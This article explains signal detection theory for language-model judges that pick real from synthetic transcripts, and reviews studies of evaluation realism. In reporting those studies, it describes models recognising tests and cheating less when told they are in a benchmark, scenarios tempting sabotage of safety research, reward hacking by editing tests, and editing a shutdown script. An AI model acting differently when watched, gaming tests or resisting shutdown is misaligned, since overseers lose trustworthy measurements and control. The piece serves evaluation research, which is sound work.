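# Signal detection theory and language model judges that must pick the real item from a pair

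## What the test asks, and how signal detection theory reads the answers

To test whether synthetic material looks real, researchers can show a language model a real item next to a synthetic one and ask which is real. Suppose the items are two transcripts of an AI system at work. In one, a programmer asks a coding assistant why a nightly backup has stopped running, and they discuss the log files. In the other, the assistant is helping a research team at an AI company and finds a chance to tamper with a safety experiment. Safety testers invented the second situation, including the team, to see what the assistant would do. The model must pick the transcript that records real use.

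A language model acts as a *judge* when it receives instructions and some material and returns a verdict in place of a human reader. The backup transcript is the *authentic item* and the laboratory transcript is the *synthetic item*. The judge sees both and must choose which is authentic, so psychologists would call the task a two-alternative *forced choice* (2AFC). The *pass rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the synthetic item. Alignment researchers call it the realism win rate when the pairs compare safety tests with real use.

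*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests like the one in the example. In these simulated scenarios, a model works as a research assistant inside a leading AI lab while the testers watch for sabotage of safety research. The study also examines whether models can tell such an evaluation from deployment, meaning real use. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and then the test measures the wrong thing. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*. The forum writer cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that a model may state it in its output or reasoning, or it may be visible only in the model's internal activity.

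Current models give good reason for the worry. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests models before their release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of episodes, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

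There is less evidence on whether this changes what models do. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one sentence at the start of the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and telling a model outright that it is in a test is much blunter than leaving a clue it has to notice. Still, if recognising a test caused a drop that large, the test would understate cheating about fivefold, which is reason enough to want test transcripts that models cannot recognise as tests.

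A judge stands in for the model under test. If the judge can pick out the synthetic transcript, the tested model perhaps could too. But a judge's answers depend both on how well it can tell real transcripts from synthetic ones and on which answer it tends to favour. A single percentage doesn't separate the two, but signal detection theory does. Engineers had developed the theory by the early 1950s for problems such as radar, where someone has to decide whether a trace on the screen is an aircraft or noise. Psychologists soon applied it to psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, by David Green and John Swets (1966), became the standard reference.

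### The evidence scale and the criterion

Signal detection theory is easiest to follow with one item at a time, so in this example the judge sees a single transcript and answers "authentic" or "synthetic". Pairs need slightly different formulas.

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* starts with someone on a foggy night who hears what might be footsteps and half sees a figure ahead. The theory assumes that the observer combines these clues into one number, the strength of the evidence that a person is there, and answers yes if the number is high enough. For the judge, the number measures how strong the evidence is that a transcript is authentic. A user who abandons a question halfway might raise it, while a password file lying exactly where a misbehaving assistant would want it might lower it.

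This number varies from item to item, because some authentic transcripts look staged and some synthetic ones are messy in the way real ones are. The numbers for many authentic items form one distribution, and those for many synthetic items form another, which has a lower average but overlaps the first. The standard version of the theory assumes that both distributions are normal (bell curves) and have the same standard deviation. The researcher can then infer the distance between the curves from the answers, without seeing the numbers.

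The judge answers "authentic" when an item lands above a point on the scale called the *criterion*, and "synthetic" when it lands below. An authentic item above the criterion is a *hit*, and a synthetic item above it is a *false alarm*. The hit rate H is the number of hits divided by the number of authentic items, and the false-alarm rate F is the number of false alarms divided by the number of synthetic items. In terms of the two curves, H is the fraction of the area under the authentic curve that lies above the criterion, and F is the same fraction for the synthetic curve.

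Lowering the criterion raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and raising it lowers both. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the only way to get more hits and fewer false alarms at once is to reduce the overlap between the distributions. In their medical example, the president of the Radiological Society of North America reported in 1949 that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. The profession found this disturbing and mysterious until it learned that the radiologists disagreed partly because they used different criteria, with some needing less evidence than others to call an image abnormal.

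Because the criterion moves both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, neither means much alone. For example, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of test episodes. Considering the question is weaker than answering it, and the figure doesn't cover real conversations. If the model also considered the question in 96% of those, then by this measure it would have no ability to tell tests from real use. Checking this would require the same count from deployment.

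### Sensitivity and bias for single items

The theory uses a function written z to turn the two rates into distances. The z of a proportion is the point on a standard normal curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of 0, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of 1, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1.

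If the judge calls 84% of authentic items authentic, then, the criterion must sit about one standard deviation below the average authentic item. In general z(H) is the distance from the criterion up to the authentic mean, and z(F) is the distance from the criterion up to the synthetic mean, which comes out negative when that mean lies below the criterion. Subtracting one from the other removes the criterion and leaves the distance between the two means. This is the *sensitivity*, d′ (read "d-prime"):

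d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A d′ of 0 means that the judge cannot tell the two kinds apart. The leaning towards one answer comes from the average of the same two distances, with the sign reversed:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

c is the distance of the criterion from the neutral point, where the two curves cross midway between the means. A negative c means the judge is biased toward answering "authentic", and a positive c means it is biased against that answer.

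Stanislaw and Todorov work through an example that applies directly here. If the synthetic mean is 0, the authentic mean is 2, the criterion is 0.5 and both standard deviations are 1, then 93.32% of the authentic curve and 30.85% of the synthetic curve lie above the criterion. Converting these rates to z-scores gives z(0.9332) = 1.5 and z(0.3085) = −0.5, so d′ = 2 and c = −0.5. These values match the setup, since the means are 2 apart and the criterion is half a standard deviation below the neutral point at 1.

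Treating authentic items as the "signal" is only a convention. A researcher studying evaluation awareness might instead count a correctly spotted test as a hit, which would reverse the sign of c and leave d′ unchanged.

Percent correct hides both quantities. The table gives four invented judges, each of which sees equal numbers of authentic and synthetic items.

| Judge | H | F | Accuracy | d′ | c |
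|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.38 | 80% | 2.36 | −0.87 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.16 | 84% | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.31 | 0.006 | 65% | 2.00 | 1.50 |

Judges A and B are both right 80% of the time, but B is much better at telling the two kinds of item apart. Its accuracy is no higher than A's because it says "authentic" too readily. With a neutral criterion, B would be right on 88% of items.

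Comparing C and D leads to the opposite error. They have the same sensitivity, but D scores 19 percentage points lower because it calls nearly everything synthetic. Judge C accepts 16% of the synthetic transcripts as authentic, while judge D accepts 0.6%. Someone who used D to test a generator of synthetic transcripts would conclude that the generator was hopeless, even though its transcripts are just as hard for D to tell from authentic ones as they are for C.

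D's criterion would be sensible for a different test set. Landy derives the best criterion for an observer who knows how common each kind of item is. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the observer should say "authentic" only when the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is to come from an authentic item than from a synthetic one, exceeds the ratio of synthetic to authentic items. If synthetic items outnumber authentic ones nine to one, the likelihood ratio has to be more than nine. For two normal curves of equal spread, the likelihood ratio at the criterion is e raised to the power c × d′, so the best c is the natural logarithm of the ratio of synthetic to authentic items, divided by d′. For D, c × d′ is 3, and e³ is about 20, so its criterion would be the best possible one if there were 20 synthetic items to every authentic one. D does badly only because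 the test set is half and half. The best criterion also shifts when one kind of error is worse than the other. An airport screener, for example, has reason to stop bags on slight evidence because a missed bomb is far worse than a needless search. The wording of a prompt probably could shift a language model judge's criterion in a similar way, for instance by warning it that many of the transcripts are fakes.

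d′ stays the same when the criterion moves only if both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal standard deviations the more doubtful assumption, and one pair of hit and false-alarm rates is not enough to test either.

### The ROC curve

The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots the hit rate (H) against the false-alarm rate (F) for every possible position of the criterion. With a very strict criterion, the judge calls almost nothing authentic and the point lies near the bottom left; with a very lax one, it calls almost everything authentic and the point lies near the top right. If the judge cannot tell the items apart, H equals F at every criterion and the curve is the diagonal. The better the judge, the further the curve bows towards the top left corner.

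In practice, the researcher asks for a rating instead of a yes or no. On a scale from 1 (surely synthetic) to 6 (surely authentic), the researcher can count only a 6 as "authentic", then a 5 or 6, and so on. Each cutoff gives its own H and F, so the six possible ratings yield five points on the curve.

Reporting the share of a judge's scores above a cutoff also involves a criterion. cheema describes a judge at Anthropic that scores transcripts of safety audits from 1 to 10 on whether the audited model internally treats the situation as a test and lets that shape what it does. Anthropic reports the share that score 6 or higher, which is 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. The criterion here is 6. Lowering it to 5 could only raise both figures, even though the models and the judge would be unchanged. No one can draw an ROC curve from these scores, because that requires transcripts for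 which the right answer is already known.

The area under the ROC curve measures sensitivity in a single number that does not depend on the criterion. It is 0.5 for a judge that cannot tell the items apart and 1 for a perfect judge. It equals the share of pairs that a judge with no bias toward either slot would get right. If the underlying distributions are normal with equal spread, d′ alone determines the area. Judges A and B have the same accuracy but areas of 0.88 and 0.95, while C and D both have an area of 0.92.

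### When a rate is 0 or 1

If a judge accepts every authentic item in the sample, its hit rate is 1 and the formula for d′ gives no finite value. This is because z(1) is infinite, since no point on the normal curve has all the area under the curve to its left. Similarly, z(0) is minus infinity, so the same problem occurs when a judge never accepts a synthetic item. This happens often with small samples and a capable judge, but it rarely means that the judge is perfect. A judge that errs on average once in 200 items will usually make no errors in a sample of 50.

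The usual remedy is the *log-linear correction*, which adds 0.5 each to the number of hits and false alarms, and 1 each to the number of authentic and synthetic items, before the rates are computed. Suppose a judge accepts all 50 authentic items and 10 of 50 synthetic ones. The corrected hit rate is 50.5/51, or 0.990, and the corrected false-alarm rate is 10.5/51, or 0.206. These give a d′ of 3.15. Those who recommend the correction apply it to all data, even when no rates are extreme, so that every judge in a comparison is treated the same way.

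Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, tested the log-linear correction on simulated observers whose true d′ he had set. He compared it with a rule that changes only rates of 0, which become 1/(2N), and rates of 1, which become 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials behind the rate. He ran 10,000 simulated experiments for each combination of d′, criterion and number of trials. The log-linear correction was usually less biased and always underestimated d′, while the 1/(2N) rule could overestimate or underestimate it. With a true d′ of 3, a strict criterion and 100 trials, the log-linear estimates averaged 2.98 and the 1/(2N) estimates 3.12.

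Neither rule gives an accurate d′ when the judge's criterion is extreme. For an observer with a true d′ of 1 who said yes to 95% of the noise items, Hautus found that the 1/(2N) rule gave an average d′ of only 0.56 after 100 trials. A corrected d′ also depends on sample size. If the judge in the example had accepted all of 500 authentic items and 100 of 500 synthetic ones, the raw rates would be the same as before, but the corrected d′ would be 3.93 instead of 3.15. Corrected values are therefore comparable only if they come from similar numbers of items. Hautus prefers to collect ratings where possible, because a judge that makes no errors at one cutoff on the rating scale will usually make some at others, and the researcher can then estimate d′ from those cutoffs without any correction.

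## Sensitivity and response bias when items come in pairs

When a judge sees two transcripts side by side, the natural rule is to pick the one with stronger evidence of being real. A judge has a position bias if it tends to prefer the item in one slot regardless of what the item is. Signal detection theory can measure how far this bias moves the judge from the natural rule.

### The difference model

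Let X1 be the strength of the evidence that the first item is authentic, and X2 the same for the second item. As with single items, the evidence has a standard deviation of 1 for both kinds of item, and its average is d′ for authentic items and 0 for synthetic ones. The judge answers "first" when the difference X1 − X2 is above a threshold k, which is 0 for an unbiased judge. A positive k makes the judge lean towards "second", because the evidence for the first item must exceed the evidence for the second by more than k, and a negative k makes it lean towards "first". Psychologists call this the *difference model*.

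Suppose the authentic item comes first. X1 then averages d′ and X2 averages 0, so the difference averages d′. The difference varies more than either item does alone, because the chance variation of both items goes into it. If the two vary independently, their variances add up to 2, which makes the standard deviation √2, or about 1.41. The judge is right when the difference is above k, and k lies (d′ − k)/√2 standard deviations below the average. Write Φ for the function that turns such a distance back into a proportion. It is the reverse of z, so Φ(1) is about 0.84. Then:

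accuracy when the authentic item is first = Φ((d′ − k)/√2)

When the authentic item comes second, the difference averages −d′, and the judge is right when it falls below k:

accuracy when the authentic item is second = Φ((d′ + k)/√2)

For an unbiased judge k is 0 and both accuracies are Φ(d′/√2). The researcher can then get sensitivity from a single percentage:

d′ = √2 × z(accuracy)

For a biased judge, the researcher needs both orders. Let H be the rate at which the judge answers "first" when the authentic item is first, and F the rate at which it answers "first" when the authentic item is second. The model gives z(H) = (d′ − k)/√2 and z(F) = (−d′ − k)/√2. Subtracting one from the other removes k, and adding them removes d′:

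d′ = [z(H) − z(F)]/√2

k = −[z(H) + z(F)]/√2

For pairs, d′ is the single-item formula, z(H) − z(F), divided by √2. Pairs are easier than single items. At a d′ of 1, an unbiased judge gets 69% of single items right and 76% of pairs. This makes z(H) − z(F) √2 times larger for pairs, so dividing by √2 puts both tasks on the same scale. Psychologists call this difference the √2 advantage of forced choice. Some textbooks skip the division and report the larger number as the forced-choice d′, so a d′ from pairs is hard to interpret if the convention isn't stated.

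Dividing by √2 applies only when the judge compares two items. In an experiment from *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, people who said they had not noticed an extra object on a screen had to say whether it was red or blue, and 58.5% were right. The question had two possible answers, but there was only one object to judge, so the researchers did not divide by √2 and got a d′ of 0.38 instead of 0.27.

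Besides being easier than single items, pairs handle unequal variance better. If authentic transcripts vary more than synthetic ones, the single-item d′ changes with the criterion. In a pair, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances whichever item comes first, so the formulas still hold. The unit of d′ is then the root mean square of the two standard deviations.

### Why pair accuracy equals the area under the ROC curve

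David Green proved in 1964 that the area under the single-item ROC curve equals an unbiased judge's accuracy on pairs.

Suppose three authentic transcripts have evidence strengths of 3, 5 and 6, and three synthetic ones have strengths of 1, 2 and 4. As the criterion drops from above 6, the hit rate rises by a third each time it passes an authentic transcript, which moves the ROC curve up. The false-alarm rate rises by a third each time it passes a synthetic one, which moves the curve right. The area under the curve therefore consists of three columns, one for each synthetic transcript, each a third wide. A column's height is the share of authentic transcripts with stronger evidence than that synthetic one, because the criterion has already passed them. The height is 2/3 for the synthetic transcript at 4 and 1 for the other two, so the area is (2/3 + 1 + 1)/3, or 8/9.

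Pairing every authentic transcript with every synthetic one gives nine pairs. A judge that always picks the transcript with stronger evidence is wrong only when the authentic transcript is at 3 and the synthetic one is at 4, so it gets 8/9 of the pairs right. Both calculations count the cases in which an authentic transcript has stronger evidence than a synthetic one, so they have to agree, including for large samples and smooth curves.

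The area under the ROC curve measures sensitivity without any assumption about the shape of the distributions. *Triangles in ROC space* (Macmillan and Creelman, 1996) presents this as the theorem's main attraction. When both distributions are normal with equal spread, the area is Φ(d′/√2).

Neuroscientists use the theorem in practice. *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* describes how an experimenter records a neuron's responses to two stimuli, draws a histogram for each, and takes the area under the resulting ROC curve as an ideal observer's forced-choice accuracy. A researcher could predict a judge's accuracy on pairs in the same way, using its ratings of single transcripts. The prediction assumes that the judge weighs a transcript the same way in a pair as it does alone, which is far from certain for a language model.

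The theorem needs the whole ROC curve, but many researchers have used only one point. A popular measure called A′ estimates the area under the curve from a single hit rate and false-alarm rate, using triangles drawn through that point. Macmillan and Creelman found 403 articles that cited A′ or closely related work and read a sample of 40. Of these, 28 used A′ or a companion measure of bias to analyse data, and in 89% of those the stated justification was that the measures make no assumptions about distributions. Macmillan and Creelman show that this is wrong, because A′ fits one family of distributions when sensitivity is low and another when it is high.

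The mistake can be large for a biased judge. Judges C and D from the earlier table differ only in their criterion and share a true area of 0.92, but A′ is 0.91 for C and 0.82 for D. Someone who used A′ to avoid assumptions would conclude that D was worse at telling the items apart.

### Balancing the order does not remove bias

Researchers who use forced choice normally put the real item first in half of the pairs and second in the other half. A judge that always answers "first" then scores 50%, instead of the 100% it would score if the real item always came first.

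A balanced order cancels position bias only when the judge has no sensitivity. The table gives the results for a judge with a d′ of 1.5 and increasing amounts of bias. The last column is the d′ that a researcher would get by putting the average accuracy into the formula for an unbiased judge.

| k | Accuracy, authentic first | Accuracy, authentic second | Average accuracy | Pass rate | d′ from the average |
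|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 86% | 86% | 14% | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 92% | 84% | 16% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 64% | 96% | 80% | 20% | 1.19 |
| 2 | 36% | 99% | 68% | 32% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 14% | 99.9% | 57% | 43% | 0.26 |

The judge is equally good at telling authentic transcripts from synthetic ones in every row, but its pass rate more than doubles between k = 0 and k = 2. A researcher who saw only the pass rates would think the synthetic transcripts had become much more realistic.

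The average falls because accuracy drops more in one order than it rises in the other. When the authentic item is second, accuracy starts at 86% and can rise by at most 14 percentage points. When the authentic item is first, accuracy can fall much further, and at k = 2 it has dropped by 49 points. The average falls for any positive d′. The rate at which accuracy changes with k depends on the height of the normal curve at (d′ − k)/√2 when the authentic item is first, and at (d′ + k)/√2 when it is second. For positive k, (d′ − k)/√2 is always closer to the centre, where the curve is higher, so accuracy falls faster with the authentic item first than it rises with the authentic item second. A bias towards "first" has the same effect with the orders exchanged. As the bias grows, the average approaches 50% but never falls below it.

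For a judge with any sensitivity, position bias always raises the pass rate. This makes a generator of synthetic transcripts look better than it is, and it looks best with the most biased judge. This matters in practice because language model judges often favour one slot.

The judge's sensitivity and bias can be calculated from its accuracy in each order, but not from the average of the two. At k = 2, the judge answers "first" on 36.2% of the pairs in which the authentic item is first, and on 0.67% of those in which it is second. These rates have z-scores of −0.354 and −2.475. Their difference is 2.121, and dividing it by √2 gives the true d′ of 1.5. Their sum is −2.828, and dividing it by −√2 gives the k of 2. An unbiased judge with a d′ of 0.65 would have the same pass rate of 32%, but it would be right on 68% of pairs in each order, instead of 36.2% in one and 99.3% in the other.

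Strong bias still makes the estimate of d′ less precise. With 100 pairs in each order, the judge in the example has roughly an even chance of making no errors when the authentic item is second. The researcher then needs the log-linear correction, which gives a d′ of 1.57. If the judge makes one error, the corrected d′ is 1.29. A single answer out of 200 changes the estimate by almost 0.3, so removing the bias (for instance by changing the prompt) is better than correcting for it afterwards, at least if the change does not affect sensitivity.

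### Bias in human forced choice

Psychologists adopted forced choice largely because they thought it was free of bias. *Alternative designs*, a teaching page from the University of New South Wales, describes forced-choice designs as "inherently less susceptible to observer bias" than yes/no tasks and notes that most vision research uses them. But *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015) reports that, for the same number of trials, yes/no estimates of the faintest detectable stimulus vary only 25–50% as much as forced-choice estimates. Most laboratories accept the extra noise because they worry more about the criterion.

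Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008), in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, tested whether the trust in forced choice was justified. In these procedures the two slots are short, consecutive intervals of time, and the observer says which one contained the target. They re-analysed 17 experiments from three laboratories and ran a new one. They found little support for the belief that the procedure is unbiased or that its structure leaves sensitivity unchanged. In their own experiment they also rejected the √2 advantage.

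The new experiment compared ordinary forced choice with a second task that had the same timing. In the second task, the target could appear in the first interval, the second, both or neither, so the observer in effect answered a yes/no question about each. Twenty observers did about 400 trials of each task. One observer found the target 92% of the time when it came first and 56% of the time when it came second. The formulas above give this person a d′ of 1.09 and a k of −0.86, a clear bias towards "first". Calculating d′ from the average accuracy of 74% would have given 0.91.

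Most of the others were far less biased. Only six of the 20 had accuracies that differed between the two orders by more than chance would explain. A researcher who assumes that k is 0 will still be wrong about a fair number of people, and can't know which ones without checking accuracy in each order separately.

Unequal accuracies don't prove that the observer is biased. People might also see better in one interval than in the other, and a single pair of accuracies can't distinguish the two explanations. Results from the second task mostly support bias. The observer with forced-choice accuracies of 92% and 56% had nearly the same sensitivity in both intervals of the second task, with d′ values of 2.00 and 1.88. The observer whose sensitivities differed most, at 3.38 and 2.39, had forced-choice accuracies of 92% and 86%, a difference that could be due to chance. If unequal sensitivity caused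 the order effects, the observer with the more unequal sensitivities should have had the larger difference in accuracy. This argument assumes that observers treated the second task as two separate yes/no questions, and they may not have.

The evidence against the √2 advantage is weaker than the evidence of bias. A clean test would compare forced choice with an ordinary yes/no task. Yeshurun and colleagues compared it with a task that demanded two judgments per trial, and people may well divide their attention differently when they have to report on both intervals. (Anyone who wants to reuse the paper's numbers should also look at its one-page corrigendum (2011) and one-page addendum (2012).)

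A later experiment by Lesmes and colleagues gave a more favourable result. They tested the same people with yes/no and forced-choice tasks and estimated the contrast at which each person's d′ reached 1, allowing for the criterion in the yes/no tasks. The thresholds differed between tasks by less than 0.5 decibels on average, or about 12% in contrast, as expected if the theory converts correctly between tasks. However, agreement in contrast is a lenient test, because a moderate error in d′ moves the threshold only a little if sensitivity rises faster than in proportion to contrast.

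Order effects can also change direction with the design of the experiment. In *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception*, participants compared the pitch of two tones, one of which was a reference. When the reference was always the lower tone, they did better if it came second. When it could be either the lower or the higher tone, they did better if it came first. A fixed bias towards one answer can't explain both results. The paper's explanation is that tones from earlier trials influenced how people heard the current ones. Earlier trials can't influence a language model that receives each pair in a new conversation, but the result is still a reason to measure order effects in every experiment rather than reuse a correction from another.

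### Undecided observers

*The difference model with guessing explains interval bias* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2010) proposes that the order effect comes entirely from guesses, and not, as assumed so far, from the observer demanding more evidence for one slot than for the other. Sometimes the two items seem equally good and the observer cannot decide. The observer must still choose, so they guess, and may guess "first" more often than "second" or the other way round.

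The model adds a zone of indifference to the difference model. The observer answers "first" when X1 − X2 is above δ and "second" when it is below −δ. In between, the observer is undecided and guesses "first" with probability g. If g is 0, the observer answers "first" only when the difference is above δ, just as a biased observer with k = δ does. For other values of g, the two models give different values for sensitivity.

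A judge with a d′ of 1.5 and a δ of 1 decides correctly on 63.8% of pairs and wrongly on 3.9%, and is undecided on the other 32.3%. If it guesses "first" on a fifth of the undecided pairs and "second" on the rest, its accuracy is 70% when the authentic item is first and 90% when it is second. A researcher who puts these rates into the formulas for a biased judge gets a k of 0.52 and a d′ of 1.27, which is lower than the true d′ of 1.5.

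If the judge guesses "first" and "second" equally often, both accuracies are 80%. The order effect disappears, so there is no sign of a problem in the data, but the formula for an unbiased judge gives a d′ of 1.19, which is a worse estimate of sensitivity than before. In a second paper, *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011), García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana found that the two models fit forced-choice data equally well, with or without order effects, but give meaningfully different estimates of sensitivity. Forced-choice answers alone are therefore not enough to determine which estimate to believe.

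Balancing the order also has a different effect in each model. In the guessing model, any accuracy gained from the guesses in one order is lost in the other, so the judge above has an average accuracy of 80% whatever the value of g. A balanced order therefore removes the effect of the guesses' direction from the pass rate, but guessing still raises that rate to 20%, from the 14% of a judge that always follows the evidence.

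García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana's remedy is to let observers say when they cannot decide. In 2010 they ran a detection task that recorded guesses explicitly, and the order effect disappeared once they separated the guesses from the other answers. In *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* they also re-analysed published data from experiments that allowed undecided answers, and those data again supported the guessing model. This is better evidence than a good fit to forced-choice answers, because the biased-criterion model does not explain why the order effect would occur only in the guesses.

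Not all the evidence supports the guessing model. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* applies it to three observers who had to find a faint striped patch and guess when unsure, with 350 trials at each contrast. The fit statistics rejected the model for one of the three, although its curve ran close to the data. It is also unclear how the model could produce the reversal in the pitch experiment. Some people may guess and others may have an off-centre criterion, and one person could do both.

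Someone who believes in a biased criterion should keep the forced choice, record accuracy in each order and compute d′ from H and F. Someone who believes in guessing should add a "cannot tell" answer. For a symmetric zone of indifference, the calculation is then simple:

d′ = [z(correct) − z(wrong)]/√2

where "correct" and "wrong" are shares of all pairs, including the undecided ones. In the example, the shares of 63.8% and 3.9% give back the true d′ of 1.5.

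A researcher who doesn't know which account is right can also add "cannot tell" and treat the three answers as a short rating scale. The researcher computes d′ from H and F twice, once counting only "first" answers as "first" and once counting "cannot tell" answers as "first" too. This works even if the zone of indifference is off-centre, so it covers a biased criterion as well as guessing. The two values of d′ should agree apart from sampling error, so comparing them provides a check on the signal detection model that forced-choice answers can't. This seems the best choice for language model judges, since the extra answer takes almost no extra effort to collect and the researcher doesn't have to decide in advance which kind of bias the judge has.

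Allowing the answer "cannot tell" makes the pass rate ambiguous. The judge with a d′ of 1.5 and a δ of 1 picks the synthetic item in 3.9% of all pairs and in 5.7% of the pairs it decides. If the researcher counts half of the undecided pairs as passes, the figure is 20%. If the same judge had always picked an item based on the evidence, the figure would have been 14%. Researchers who allow "cannot tell" therefore need to report the share of undecided pairs and how they counted them along with the pass rate.

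## The realism win rate and what it has found

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) introduced the definition of the realism win rate that later studies use. The researcher pairs one evaluation transcript with each of N deployment transcripts. The judge learns from the prompt that one transcript in each pair comes from a synthetic evaluation and the other from a real user, then ranks the two from least to most realistic. If the judge ranks the evaluation transcript as more realistic in w of the N pairs, its realism win rate is w/N. The rate for a set of evaluation transcripts is the average over the set.

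The judge compares every evaluation transcript with every deployment transcript, as in the nine-pair example used above to explain the ROC curve. With 50 evaluation transcripts and 25 deployment transcripts, it ranks 1,250 pairs. If it picks the evaluation transcript as the real one in 125 of them, the realism win rate is 10% and the judge's accuracy is 90%. For a judge that always picks the transcript with stronger evidence, the realism win rate is therefore 1 minus the area under its ROC curve.

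Most of the evaluation transcripts in these studies come from Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. An *auditor* model reads a short scenario description, called the seed instruction, and plays both the user and the computer environment for the *target* model being tested. Another model then scores the transcript for misbehaviour.

A simpler way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often the target mentions that it might be in a test. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) treat that count as a lower bound, because a model can be aware without saying so. They treat the ability to pick out tests when asked as closer to an upper bound. This upper bound seems right for a judge that does its best, since a model in the middle of a test has no second transcript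 to compare and hasn't been told to look for clues. But position bias raises the realism win rate, so a biased judge may be better at recognising tests than its win rate suggests.

### Task-driven and environment-driven awareness

Kissane and colleagues based the metric on a comparison by Souly and colleagues, whose judge had the opposite task of picking which of two transcripts was more likely to come from an evaluation. Souly and colleagues randomised the order of the transcripts and drew the wording of the question from a set of eight prompts. The judge wrote a short explanation before it answered. They reported accuracy instead of the pass rate.

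Souly and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a transcript can look like a test. *Task-driven* awareness comes from what the model has to do, and *environment-driven* awareness comes from how convincingly the auditor simulates the user and the computer. Examples of task cues in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) are unusual authority, access to sensitive information and contradictory goals. Its examples of environment cues are implausible users, inconsistent tool results and obviously planted temptations. That release of Petri added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and triggers a rewrite if the move looks unrealistic. The classifier is hard to calibrate because it should remove environment cues but leave most task cues, such as the authority a model needs in a scenario about abuse of authority.

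Souly and colleagues say task-driven awareness may be unavoidable, because many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet. They add that this awareness wouldn't matter much if real use contained the same mix of tasks, since the model would then be just as suspicious there. For sabotage of safety research, the mix in real use is clearly different.

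To measure the environment's contribution separately, they held the tasks constant. They collected AISI staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used a language model to summarise the task in each one. They gave these everyday tasks to Petri so that the real and simulated transcripts covered the same kinds of work. They also inspected the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers and reproduced its tools and context management in the target's environment, instead of letting the auditor make them up.

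Most of the Claude models that Souly and colleagues tested did worse than chance at telling these simulations from real sessions. The best, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, which is a pass rate of 38%. But when they ran their sabotage scenarios in the same surroundings, every model rated them as more test-like than real use, often citing the high stakes and sensitive subject matter in its reasoning. The new surroundings still helped. When Sonnet 4.5 compared sabotage transcripts from the rebuilt version with ones from the original Petri, it picked the original as more test-like 74% of the time.

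The results on everyday tasks suggest that the environment was nearly good enough to fool these models, but the comparison is flawed because all the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, while the simulated ones came from whichever model was judging. Opus 4.1 therefore had to choose between its own work and another model's. If it judged its own style more natural, its accuracy would fall even if the simulation was poor.

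### Real prompts, tools and codebases

Kissane and colleagues took a more direct approach to the environment by giving the auditor a library of real codebases, tool definitions and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). The auditor could search the library through an index and copy or adapt what it found.

They tested the library on five scenarios about *reward hacking*, which means satisfying a check by cheating instead of doing the work. In each scenario, the user asks the target to fix code so that a failing test passes, and tells it not to change the test. The test contains a condition that no correct code can meet, which puts pressure on the target to change the test anyway. Sonnet 4.5 was auditor, target and judge. They ran ten audits per scenario and used 25 of Kissane's own Claude Code sessions as the reference set.

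Ordinary Petri audits won 4.6% of their pairs, and audits with the full library won 32.8%. Adding system prompts and tools without the codebases also raised the rate substantially. The library was assembled with these scenarios in mind and included, for example, a real bug from the plotting package Matplotlib. This might have inflated the win rate, but less relevant codebases lowered it only slightly in a follow-up experiment.

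For one scenario, Kissane and colleagues also examined the judge's reasoning when it correctly identified the audit. With the library, the judge cited an overly clean transcript much less often. It cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a larger environment is harder for the auditor to track.

The sevenfold increase in the realism win rate did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. Either recognising the test had little effect on its behaviour in these scenarios, or the audits were still too easy to recognise for a difference to show. Kissane and colleagues raise the second possibility, suggesting that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain of its situation. At a win rate of 32.8%, the judge still picked the real item in about two-thirds of the pairs.

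The library helped much less in a scenario about shutdown. In the original version, the target has administrator rights and is working through a queue of simple coding problems when it receives an alert that a script will shut it down and replace it with a newer model. It has permission to edit the script. The win rate for these audits was near zero even with the library. Kissane and colleagues rewrote the seed instruction so that the alert would interrupt a long machine learning project. That change alone raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the library raised it only to 19.3%.

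They conclude that the task was the bottleneck, and the small gain from the library supports this. But the rewrite also gave the auditor a more detailed and coherent setting to simulate, so some of the improvement to 15.0% may be due to the environment. The two are hard to separate when the seed instruction specifies both.

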